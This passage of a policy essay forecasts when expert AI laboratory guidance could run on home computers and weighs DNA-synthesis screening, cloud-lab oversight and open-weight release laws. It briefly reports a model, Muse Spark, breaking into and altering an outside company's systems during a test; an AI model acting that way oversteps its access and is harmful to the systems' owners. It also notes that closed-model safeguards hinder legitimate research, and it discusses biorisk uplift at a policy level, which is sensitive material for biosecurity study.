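Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act on 29 January 2026 and announced it on 4 February (Bergeson and Hutton, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026). Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, is the cosponsor. The bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require DNA makers to screen both orders and customers, whoever is paying. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter calling for compulsory screening (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*,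 2026).

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and hadn't become law by mid-November. The House has a bill with similar aims, H.R. 10197, which PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists as introduced on 31 August and referred to committee. In July the House passed a milder measure, which the House Science Committee's *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* describes as supporting voluntary standards "without regulation". Any of these bills that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

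The White House moved faster, issuing a policy on 5 November 2026 that replaces the 2024 rules and takes full effect in October 2027. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the changes in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone with federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, will test the screening systems instead of relying on companies' claims about them. Suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

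The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. Under the new rules, these machines must not run any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorized, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked.

The person in the home-expert forecast has no federal grant, so the policy doesn't apply to them. Many suppliers will probably screen every customer anyway, because running two systems is a nuisance and some already screen everyone by choice, but only legislation can require it. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting in Science, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford, who called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but wasn't sure NIST would get the money to carry it out. The House's voluntary-standards bill could help, because it authorizes $5 million a year for NIST from 2027 to 2031,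 according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50.

Other governments are moving in the same direction. The EU has included screening in its proposed Biotech Act, Britain has made compulsory screening a priority, and New Zealand has introduced legislation. IFP cites a British estimate that every £1 spent on compulsory screening would save society £3.50, though any such figure depends heavily on the assumed likelihood of a man-made pandemic. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign companies want American customers. According to the essay, this has already happened at least once. A German supplier said it had adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants.

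### Laboratories that run the experiments

An automated laboratory can do some of the lab work that a person would otherwise do by hand. With one kind, called a cloud laboratory, the customer specifies an experiment over the internet, machines carry it out, and the customer receives the data.

OpenAI and the American company Ginkgo Bioworks have connected a model directly to such a laboratory. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) describes how GPT-5 designed and ran 36,000 experiments in a closed loop, using the results of each batch to plan the next. The aim was to lower the cost of making proteins without living cells, and OpenAI reported a 40% reduction. A person who did 50 experiments each working day would need almost three years to do as many.

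The experiments were variations on one kind of reaction, though, which is the sort of work machines do best. Experts told Teran that cloud laboratories can automate particular workflows but can't yet handle the range of tasks a human researcher does. A beginner with a varied project would still have to do much of it by hand. Teran expects this to change within two to five years if AI systems can design, test and learn in a continuous cycle. Such systems might remove the need for hands-on laboratory expertise.

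That would solve the beginner's largest problem, but a company would have to agree to run the experiment. The operator of a cloud laboratory knows who its customers are, can ask what an experiment is for, and can refuse to run it. Companies and universities are the most likely customers, and a private person with no affiliation might struggle to open an account. In the United States, operators seem to have wide discretion over these decisions, since the Congressional Research Service found no single federal law that governs laboratory safety and security in general.

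Someone who runs a model locally therefore loses much of that privacy when the model sends work to someone else's robots. For this reason, IFP recommends securing cloud laboratories and contract research companies. In November, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) announced a Sentinel Bio program to do so. This control would weaken if capable laboratory robots became cheap enough to own at home, but the best current systems are far from that.

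### Specialist software without a specialist

Biologists also use AI models trained on biological data, such as programs that predict the shape of a protein. Until recently, people usually needed programming skills and some knowledge of biology to use them well. Coding agents, which write and run software from plain instructions, are lowering that requirement. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, published by the research organization GovAI) reports that someone with no background in biology could adapt one of these models in a weekend with a coding agent's help.

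That person was an AI engineer, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone could do it. It also had no comparison group working without an agent. But AI is much better suited to software than to bench work, because an agent can run its own code, see the error and try again within minutes. Teran reports that coding agents have made biological software more accessible to researchers, although safeguards on closed models often hinder legitimate work.

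The Congressional Research Service points out that someone has to physically make and test an AI-generated design to know whether it works. Righetti and colleagues therefore want governments to put more effort into DNA screening and oversight of cloud laboratories, which a coding agent can't bypass as easily as it can change software.

### What is getting cheaper and what can be controlled

| Input | Is it getting cheaper or easier to get? | Who can control it |
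|---|---|---|
| Expert advice | Yes, quickly | The developer of a closed model; almost nobody once weights are public |
| Specialist biological software | Yes, with coding agents | Developers who keep their tools closed |
| Synthetic DNA | Yes | Suppliers and the governments that regulate them |
| Automated experiments | Yes, for narrow tasks | The laboratory's operator |
| Basic equipment and supplies | Somewhat | Hardly anyone, because they have so many ordinary uses |
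| Space, time and persistence | Not much | Nobody |
| Secrecy | Easier for advice, no easier for orders | Suppliers that check customers and keep records |

Controls on materials can work even when controls on models have failed. Christine Wormuth, who heads NTI, calls the purchase of synthetic DNA the point where "digital ideas become physical reality". A downloaded model can answer any number of questions and costs almost nothing to copy, but DNA has to come from a factory or a specialized machine, and each new project needs a new supply. If a government tightens its rules on DNA next year, the new rules will apply to every order placed after that, including orders from people who downloaded their models long before.

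Such a control also preserves most of the benefits of a home expert. The farmer doesn't need synthetic DNA to test soil, and a school that orders a harmless gene should face little more than an identity check. Much better screening could prevent most of the deaths in Greenblatt's estimate.

Nobody should count on screening forever. Monrad and colleagues, who have promoted it for years, write that changes in technology could make it less robust than they had hoped. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, whom 王 also quotes, sees it as one measure among many and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparation, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

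## When it could happen and how uncertain the date is

The date at which an AI laboratory expert could run on a home computer is a simple sum:

date at home = date a closed model passes the expert threshold + home lag

The home lag already includes the open-weight lag. If the home lag is 12 months and the open-weight lag is four, the home model arrives 12 months after the closed one, not 16.

The mistake is easy to make because people sometimes estimate the home lag in two stages. In July 2026 the blogger solresol guessed that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 8 months, and that the same ability takes another 10 to 20 months to reach a gaming card. The whole home lag in that estimate is the sum of the two stages, 14 to 28 months.

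### Three illustrations

The table applies the sum to a threshold passed at the end of 2026, 2028 or 2035. These years are illustrations, not predictions.

| Closed model passes the threshold | Home lag of 6 months | Home lag of 12 months | Home lag of 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Mid-2027 | End of 2027 | End of 2029 |
| End of 2028 | Mid-2029 | End of 2029 | End of 2031 |
| End of 2035 | Mid-2036 | End of 2036 | End of 2038 |

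The two shorter lags are the ends of the range that Epoch AI measured in 2025, and its newer ECI figures support the longer one. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, an open model from April 2026 that fits on one gaming card at 4 bits, scores 145.0 on the ECI. That is just above Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out a little over 12 months earlier. Given the plausible range for the small model's score, the lag could be anywhere from 10 to 16 months.

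A lag of 36 months is possible if laboratory expertise needs most of what a very large model knows. At the densing law's pace of one halving in size every three and a half months, a model matching Kimi K3 would fit on one graphics card after about 20 months. K3 was already about five months behind the closed models, so home computers would lag them by about 25 months. If each halving took six months, the lag would be about 39 months.

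The date varies by nine years across the range of threshold dates, but by only two and a half across the range of home lags. Suppose someone's estimate of the threshold date has a standard deviation (roughly, a typical error) of three years, and their estimate of the home lag has one of nine months. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the sum is √(3² + 0.75²), or about 3.1 years. Learning the exact home lag would reduce it only to 3 years.

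The lag matters much more to anyone who thinks a closed model has already passed the threshold, because it is the only thing they still have to estimate. On their view, the world has until 2027 to prepare if the lag is short, or 2029 if it is long.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

People who forecast "expert help" often mean different things by it. *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds*, a forum post from the second half of 2025, gives one forecaster's median dates for four levels of help with biological weapons. The forecaster thought AI could already help experts with known weapons and would be able to help novices with them by late 2025. The forecaster expected that by late 2026 AI would be able to help experts develop new weapons, and that by early 2028 it could help novices do so. One person's dates, based on the same evidence, therefore differ by more than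 two years depending on who gets the help and what they do with it.

The last of these levels is the closest to the expert threshold, though it is more demanding because it involves original research. The forecaster pictures an expert guiding a few people with biology degrees only by phone, email and video, which would be hard even for a human expert.

GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a much lower bar. It estimates the danger if AI let an extra 10 in every 100 science graduates complete a hard virology task and also helped them plan an attack. The Active Site trial's tasks were different and easier, but a rise of that size there would have meant about 17% of beginners finishing instead of 7%. That would be a serious change in risk, but the model would not replace a specialist, because five out of six people would still fail.

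Some company tests may have the opposite problem. AI Frontiers warned that developers were starting to set their thresholds for concern so high that a real virologist could fall below them. If developers raise the threshold whenever a model reaches it, it will always seem a year or two away.

The date also depends on the kind of work. For biology done entirely on a computer, closed models may already have passed the threshold. Zhang and colleagues, in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), concluded that people with limited training could perform at or above expert level with a model's help. Expert help with data analysis could therefore be available on a private computer years before expert help with delicate bench work.

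A model could also pass the threshold for bench work without anyone noticing. The Active Site trial took more than a year to set up and run. If a closed model passed the threshold this month, a new trial of that size might not show it until early 2028. If home models lag closed ones by 12 months, people could be running an equally good model at home by the end of 2027, before anyone had published proof that a model had passed the threshold.

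Progress could also speed up or slow down. The ECI frontier has risen about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI found that models without this kind of reasoning had improved by only 6 points a year. More recently, the frontier rose from 162.5 in June 2026 to 174 in November, a pace of nearly 28 points a year. If the expert threshold were 28 points above today's best model, a figure chosen only for illustration, closed models would reach it in late 2027 at the recent pace, in late 2028 at 14 points a year, and in mid-2031 at 6.

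The 28 points are arbitrary, because nobody knows what ECI score, if any, corresponds to guiding a beginner. Every forecast that extends a trend needs a similar guess. The forum post gets its late-2026 date for helping experts with new weapons by extending METR's measurements of how long a software task a model can finish. GPT-5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person 2 hours 17 minutes, and that task length had been doubling about every four months. Two doublings would bring the length to eight hours by about April 2026, and two more would raise the success rate on eight-hour tasks to about 80% by December. The arithmetic is sound, but the forecaster had to assume that a model this good at software could also greatly help a biologist. The forecaster called METR's figures "at best very weak proxies".

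Developers might slow down on purpose. *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that by September 2026 several executives had endorsed slower development for safety. One was Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who proposed evaluators working inside the leading companies, common standards among democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. Ferguson (2026) treats this proposal with some scorn in *AIpocalypse Now*. The ECI doesn't show a slowdown yet, and Anthropic set the new record in November.

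The home lag is also uncertain, because small models do worst at recalling rare facts and nobody knows how much that matters in laboratory work. The lag for laboratory guidance may be close to the lag on general tests if stored documents can fill most of the gaps, but it could be two or three times as long if expertise depends on thousands of half-remembered details that a person wouldn't think to look up.

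Someone also has to keep publishing strong models. If every capable developer stopped, small models could still improve for a while, because people could keep compressing and retraining the large models they had already downloaded. But an ability that no published model had would stay off home computers until someone released or stole a model that had it. The lag could then last years or decades. This is the main exception to the rule that the lag matters less than the threshold.

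### What forecasters have predicted

None of the best-known forecasts gives a date when expert AI laboratory help could be available on a private computer. They predict epidemics, trial results, attacks or the general progress of AI, so each provides at most part of what is needed to estimate that date.

The closest thing to an expert consensus is a survey from the Forecasting Research Institute, published in July 2025 as *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). The institute's announcement, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, says that 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters took part. The participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then gave new estimates assuming that AI had reached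 various abilities by early 2026.

The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Under the same condition, the superforecasters' median rose only from 0.38% to 0.7%. If AI enabled half of non-experts to complete a hard virology task, the median expert put the chance at 1.25%. With strong safeguards on AI and compulsory screening of DNA orders, the experts' median fell back to 0.4%. But those safeguards included keeping the most capable models closed, so the 0.4% doesn't apply if people can run those models at home.

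Most respondents thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025, only months after the survey.

o3's result was already public when the Forecasting Research Institute ran its later survey, about the Active Site trial. The 77 people it asked about a very similar epidemic in 2028 again gave a median of 0.3%, so it would be wrong to conclude that the experts' estimate is now 1.5%. Many of the 77 may not have taken the earlier survey, or may not have known about o3. But people may also take a test less seriously once a model has passed it and nothing terrible has happened.

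The later survey has the most direct forecasts of bench work. After learning how few beginners had finished the trial's core tasks, forecasters predicted what would happen if someone repeated the trial with newer models. Their median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would finish those tasks in 2026 and 11% in 2030, even with that year's best models. If they are right, closed models won't pass the expert threshold for this kind of work until after 2030, which would rule out expert help with it from a home computer before the 2030s.

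These numbers may be too low. Half of the forecasters answered between 6% and 7.5% for 2026, a difference of about one participant in a group of 77. They seem to have stayed very close to the 2025 result. Yet by the rough calculation from the trial's records, better advice on a single task might have raised the 2025 success rate to about 10%.

The trial's results didn't change most people's view of the danger much. Of the 65 who answered the follow-up, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their definition of a human-caused outbreak includes laboratory accidents, so even a correct estimate wouldn't show how much of the risk comes from people with AI at home.

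In October 2026, the Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Stephen Casper and colleagues. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out the likely causes. This one ends with nine predictions about how the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack might happen, worded so that events could prove them wrong. The attack could be biological, chemical or a cyberattack, so a cyberattack could confirm or refute some of the predictions without providing any evidence about whether beginners can do laboratory work.

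The blogger solresol does forecast home use, but of a general level of ability. He expected a model as capable as Claude Mythos to run on a consumer graphics card in 2028, or perhaps 2029. He started counting from the end of 2026, when he thought OpenAI and Google would have comparable models. Counting from April 2026, when Anthropic launched Mythos Preview, the same home lag gives a date between mid-2027 and August 2028. Mythos Preview may also be well below the expert threshold for bench work. (He describes himself as "demonstrably terrible at forecasting", and says he is usually too cautious.)

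Forecasts about AI in general vary even more. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, from November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion Patel also published in November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil also saw about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

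If Patel is right, and "every field" includes coaching a beginner at a bench, closed models will pass the expert threshold by 2030. Models that run on home computers would pass it by 2031 if they lag by 12 months, or by 2033 if they lag by 36. Erdil's median is harder to convert into a date for the expert threshold, because full automation means replacing human labor, including physical work, while the threshold requires only good guidance for a person doing the work. Someone could consistently expect full automation in 2040 and a laboratory guide ten years earlier.

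### How earlier forecasts turned out

Long before chatbots, people were predicting that individuals would gain this kind of power. In *Innovation's Darker Future*, a Brookings Institution essay on technology and the US Constitution, Wittes (2010) imagined a graduate student in 2025 making a deadly virus without the university noticing. He wrote that society would probably have to confront the power of individuals to cause epidemics "by 2025, if not far sooner".

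Wittes based his argument on DNA synthesis becoming cheaper and faster, a trend that one expert he cited compared to the progress of computer chips. He was right about the trend, and synthetic DNA has become far cheaper since. Yet 2025 ended without a known epidemic of the kind he described. Although DNA had become cheap, an attacker still needed skill, time, equipment and the wish to kill people. The more Wittes read, the more it puzzled him that no catastrophic attack had happened yet, which in hindsight was a sign that his argument had left something out.

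It is still hard to say that Wittes was wrong, because he predicted an ability, not an attack, and mostly had in mind people with basic training in genetic engineering. If about 100,000 people can already engineer a pandemic virus, as one campaign group estimates, then some individuals do have this power. But if he meant that ordinary people would have it by 2025, he was much too early. His forecast didn't include a test that could settle the question. The 2025 forum post has the same problem, since its date for AI that can help novices has passed and people still disagree about whether AI can help them.

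Forecasts with a clear test are easier to judge:

| Forecast | What it expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Kaufman, 2023 | Very good public models within a few years, usable with one good graphics card | The models arrived, but the best are far too big for one card |
| Median respondent in Williams and colleagues' survey | AI matches a top team of virologists on a written test after 2030 | It had done so by April 2025 |
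| Median forecaster before the Active Site results, 2025 | 27% of beginners with AI finish the core tasks | 5.2% finished |
| solresol, July 2026 | Open-weight models capable of cyber warfare between April and August 2027 | GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview on a hacking test in August 2026 |

Forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on written tests and at hacking, and overestimated how well beginners would do at lab work. These four forecasts are a small sample, chosen for relevance rather than at random. But the pattern makes sense, because feedback comes much faster on a computer than in a lab.

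Specialists' forecasts were no better than generalists'. Virologists' median forecast for the AI group in the Active Site trial was 40%, compared with 16% for superforecasters. The virologists' forecast may have been higher because experts in a skill can forget how hard it was to learn. The difference could also be partly chance, since only 17 virologists took part.

The final date is the threshold date plus the home lag. This record suggests doubting both early threshold dates based on exam scores and long home lags based on the assumption that small models will soon stop improving. The first error would make the final date too early and the second would make it too late, so a forecast that makes both could still be about right.

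Knowing when home expertise will arrive wouldn't tell us when the danger will be greatest. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses older forecasts to estimate the yearly risk of an engineered pandemic that kills more than 1% of humanity. Specialists expected the risk to be nearly twice as high in 2030–2050 as in 2023–2030, and both they and superforecasters expected it to fall after 2050. They may have expected defenses to catch up. If so, the world may be much better prepared for a home expert that arrives in 2038 than for one that arrives in 2028.

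### What should change the estimate

New evidence should affect the threshold date, the home lag or both. The table lists some useful observations and whether each should move the date at home earlier or later.

| Observation | What it would change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Over 15% of beginners with 2026 models finish the Active Site tasks, well ahead of an internet-only group | Threshold date | Earlier |
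| A trial several times larger than Active Site's finds no benefit from 2026 models | Threshold date | Later |
| A camera system guides beginners through weeks of unfamiliar work without recordings of experts doing it | Threshold date | Much earlier |
| The frontier falls back to about 6 ECI points a year | Threshold date | Later |
| A model that fits on one gaming card recalls facts as well as the best large models of a year before | Home lag | Earlier |
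| Small models keep improving on exams but not at recalling facts | Home lag | Later |
| The leading open developers stop publishing their best weights | Home lag | Later, perhaps by many years |

15% is higher than three quarters of the forecasters expected even for 2030. If a trial with 2026 models reached it, most of them would have been at least four years too pessimistic about AI's usefulness in the lab. But in a group of 77, 15% is only 12 people finishing, so a larger trial would be more convincing.

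Another record score on a virology exam should hardly change the estimated date, because the models that set earlier records did little to help beginners with laboratory work. A biological attack by someone who had used AI would also be weak evidence, unless investigators could establish what the attacker already knew and what the model added. If the attacker was a trained scientist who had used a closed model for routine questions, the attack would be very little help in estimating when a beginner could do the same work at home.

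## Whether laws and release rules could prevent it

Laws could probably delay expert AI laboratory help on home computers, perhaps by years, but they are unlikely to prevent it for good. A delay only requires most of the few companies able to build the best models to withhold their models' weights for a while, whereas to prevent it, every country with a capable developer would have to keep enforcing a rule against release indefinitely, because weights released in one country can be copied worldwide.

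Most existing and proposed rules would work, if at all, by preventing open-weight models from passing the expert threshold after closed models do. Limits on computing power could also slow the development of closed models, and leaving dangerous material out of training data could keep some knowledge out of downloaded models. All of these measures have to be in force before the first release of a model past the threshold.

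### Limits on training

A government can't inspect every AI project, so laws often single out models by how much computing their training used. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. California's law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Few companies can afford training on this scale, and they need data centers that are hard to hide, so regulators know whom to supervise.

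However, these thresholds can miss the models that matter most for home use. A standard estimate of the computing in the main stage of training is:

operations = 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter version, which fits on one gaming graphics card, that works out to about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, below the European threshold and about a fourteenth of California's. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, so its training would reach the European threshold at 16 trillion tokens and California's at 160 trillion. Later training also counts toward these thresholds, but Kimi K3, one of the largest open models, might still fall short of California's.

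A lower threshold would cover more small models, including many harmless ones, and regulators would have to keep lowering it as training became more efficient. Small models learn a lot from large ones through distillation, though, so a rule that kept the largest models closed would still affect small open models by removing the best open models to distill from.

Governments can also control the chips used for training, which only a handful of companies make. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. This slows Chinese developers, but they can partly make up for it because copying an advance takes less computing than making it. Some chips also reach China despite the restrictions. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes congressional hearings in December about Nvidia chips diverted to China through a company called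 Megaspeed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he had been unaware of this. Even perfect chip controls on China wouldn't stop an American company from publishing its model's weights.

### Rules on release

Until a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody else should have them, so release is the best moment to intervene. A government can require the developer to report on the risks, pass a test or get a licence. It can also make the developer pay for any harm the model later causes.

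American state laws mostly require reports. Under California's SB 53, developers must publish safety frameworks and, before releasing a new frontier model, summarize its abilities and the results of tests for catastrophic risk. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act requires incident reports within 72 hours, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Illinois has taken up a similar bill, SB 315.

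Such laws make it harder to hide a danger, but California's doesn't require developers to get approval before releasing a model. A developer could truthfully report that its model helps beginners a great deal in the laboratory and then publish the weights, as long as its own framework allowed it.

The EU's AI Act goes further. It excuses open models from some paperwork, but not if they pose a systemic risk. Developers of those models must assess and reduce the dangers whether or not they publish the weights. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 helps them comply. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code concentrates on safeguards before release and warnings to later users because misuse of downloaded models is hard to monitor. The Act gave the European Commission the power, from August 2026, to fine developers and to demand that they restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Even if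 a company takes down its download page, though, it has no way to recall copies that people have already downloaded.

The White House has a voluntary program that reviews certain closed models for their hacking abilities. According to The Next Web, the program left out open models as of August 2026. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) attributes the omission partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new trade group, after some officials had suggested restricting Chinese open models. MacCarthy thinks the omission makes no sense. During a test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got into an outside company's systems and altered them, and Meta was planning to publish the weights of a newer version, which wouldn't make that version any safer.

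Members of Congress have three broader proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to have advanced models evaluated and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, a change from earlier in the year. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discussed an OpenAI plan for Congress to adopt the states' rules nationally and then stop states from making their own. If the final bills count publishing weights as a release, any of them could keep an American company from publishing a dangerous model.

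Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so they couldn't publish the weights without it. The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models even before employees use them. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding safety standards, so it would leave more to the regulator's judgment.

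The original FRONTIER Act, described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), shows how a law written with closed models in mind can fit open ones badly. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, notes that the act counted unauthorized access to a model's weights as a critical safety incident. Under that definition, stealing a closed model would be an incident, but downloading an equally capable model that a company had released publicly would not, because the download would be authorized.

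Emergency powers have a similar problem. Jacobs' office says in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that the SAFE AI Act would let the government stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). A developer can do this on its own servers but not on other people's computers. Depending on how courts read it, the requirement would either ban open-weight releases of those systems or leave downloaded copies unaffected.

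The bills may also come too late. Like the bills on DNA screening, they will almost certainly lapse when this Congress ends in January. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, which would be December 2028 if Congress passed it in June 2027. If a closed model crosses the expert threshold at the end of 2026 and open models trail by four months, an open model would cross it in spring 2027, before the act gave the government even its emergency powers.

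China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues found that the rules focus on issues such as content and intellectual property.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it means for open weights |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Safety duties for the most powerful open models |
| California's SB 53 | In force | A public report before release, but no approval |
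| White House program | Voluntary | Reportedly left open models out as of August |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Proposed | The government could block a dangerous release |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced on 3 December | A developer would need approval first |
| SAFE AI Act | Draft published on 2 December | Government tests first, with power to block |
| China's 2023 measures | In force | Mostly rules on content |

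Compulsory tests can affect a model's release only if they come before it. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai had published the weights. CAISI could still use its findings to warn defenders, but not to change the release.

What the tests measure also matters. If developers had to show that a model's safeguards would hold after release, no open model with dangerous knowledge could pass, because people who run the model themselves can get around its safeguards. Critics suspect that some companies want this result. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, notes that large American companies are warning of risks just as cheaper Chinese open models threaten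 their business. A fairer test would measure what a model can do with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did before it released gpt-oss. Such a test would exclude dangerous open models, even those trained to refuse harmful requests, while allowing harmless ones to pass.

Export controls can apply to weights as well as chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule covering the weights of the most powerful closed models, but it exempted published weights, and the Trump administration scrapped the rule in May. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights if they apply at the right points. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* criticizes the government for ending its temporary export controls on an Anthropic model in 2026 without explaining why. Officials can reverse a mistaken restriction but not a release.

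Under a liability law, the government wouldn't have to predict which models are dangerous. A company that might have to pay for a catastrophe would have a reason to find out for itself, and so would its insurer. But the damage from a pandemic would far exceed what any AI company owns, and an American court would struggle to collect from a developer in Beijing. Victims would also have to show which model the attacker had used, perhaps on a computer that nobody ever finds. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. This seems aimed at AI agents that run out of control rather than at people who deliberately use a model to plan an attack, since in that case the model is doing what its user intended.

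### What developers choose to do

Developers can delay or withhold a model without a law requiring it. In 2019 OpenAI, worried about misuse, released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages over nine months, starting with the smallest version. Two graduate students built and released an equivalent about two months before OpenAI released the full model. They could do this because GPT-2 was cheap to train, and students couldn't do the same with a frontier model. But how much time a developer gains from a staged release still depends on how soon someone else can publish an equally good model.

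Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks, which gave its security partners a short head start. By 24 September, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) had listed the model among the capable open-weight models that anyone could download.

Özcan and colleagues suggest giving the weights of the most capable models only to vetted researchers, much as some medical databases restrict who can download their records. Meta tried this in February 2023 with its first LLaMA model, and within about two weeks someone had posted the weights on a file-sharing network. Özcan and colleagues also suggest letting researchers work with a model in a controlled environment without giving them the weights. That is much safer, but it wouldn't let a clinic run the model on its own computer.

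A company can also stop releasing open models, but when only one company does this, it mostly affects whose model people download. After GPT-2, OpenAI released no open-weight language model for six years, until gpt-oss in 2025. Meanwhile, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and others built the open models that people used instead.

This is why some people want more American open models. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* says that Chinese laboratories have become the default source of open weights worldwide, and proposes a legal safe harbor for open weights in America. Hedlin wants the US to make safer open models a national priority. Good American models might win over farms, schools and clinics, but someone who wanted help with a weapon would choose the least restricted model.

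### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers could also publish models trained without the most dangerous material. The filtering experiment with small models suggests that leaving this material out adds little to the cost of training and is fairly hard to undo. Moonshot reduced the hacking data used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, which suggests that a leading developer is willing to do something similar with a very large model.

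Özcan and colleagues describe other defenses that developers could build into the weights. Some methods are meant to make safeguards harder to remove, and others encrypt the weights so that only authorized users can modify them. Unlearning is meant to erase dangerous knowledge after training, but the knowledge may return if someone trains the model again. All of these methods are at an early stage.

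Filtering works best for knowledge that has few harmless uses, but most laboratory skill has many. The Active Site trial used harmless materials, and a model with no knowledge of dangerous viruses might have helped its participants just as much. If a developer removed everything that could help with a harmful project, including how to keep cells alive or find out why an experiment failed, the model would be useless to students as well. Filtering can therefore make a home expert less dangerous, but any model that is generally useful at the bench can still help someone who supplies the filtered information in their own documents.

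It would also be hard to check whether developers obeyed a law that required filtering, since many don't publish their training data. Regulators could instead test whether the finished model has the knowledge that filtering was supposed to remove. But if one capable developer in a country without such a law published an unfiltered model, people could use that.

### Download sites and private copies

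MacCarthy thinks governments could enforce a ban on dangerous open models through the websites that host them and the companies that rent out servers. Most people would have to use one or the other, and American law can reach Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Some people would still get the models, just as some still get illegal guns, but MacCarthy argues that driving the models underground would deter ordinary companies and users. The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, objects that weights spread around the world within minutes, so a US ban would stop only legitimate American users.

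Which of them is right depends partly on the size of the model. On a connection of 100 megabits a second, Kimi K3's 1,560 GB would take about 35 hours to download, and hardly anyone could run it without renting a server. A 16 GB model takes about 21 minutes and runs on a gaming graphics card. Controls on hosting therefore work better against the largest models than against those people can run at home. They might still delay expert help on a home computer, because developers often make good small models from large ones. But Alibaba runs its own site for sharing models, ModelScope, where an American ban would be hard to enforce.

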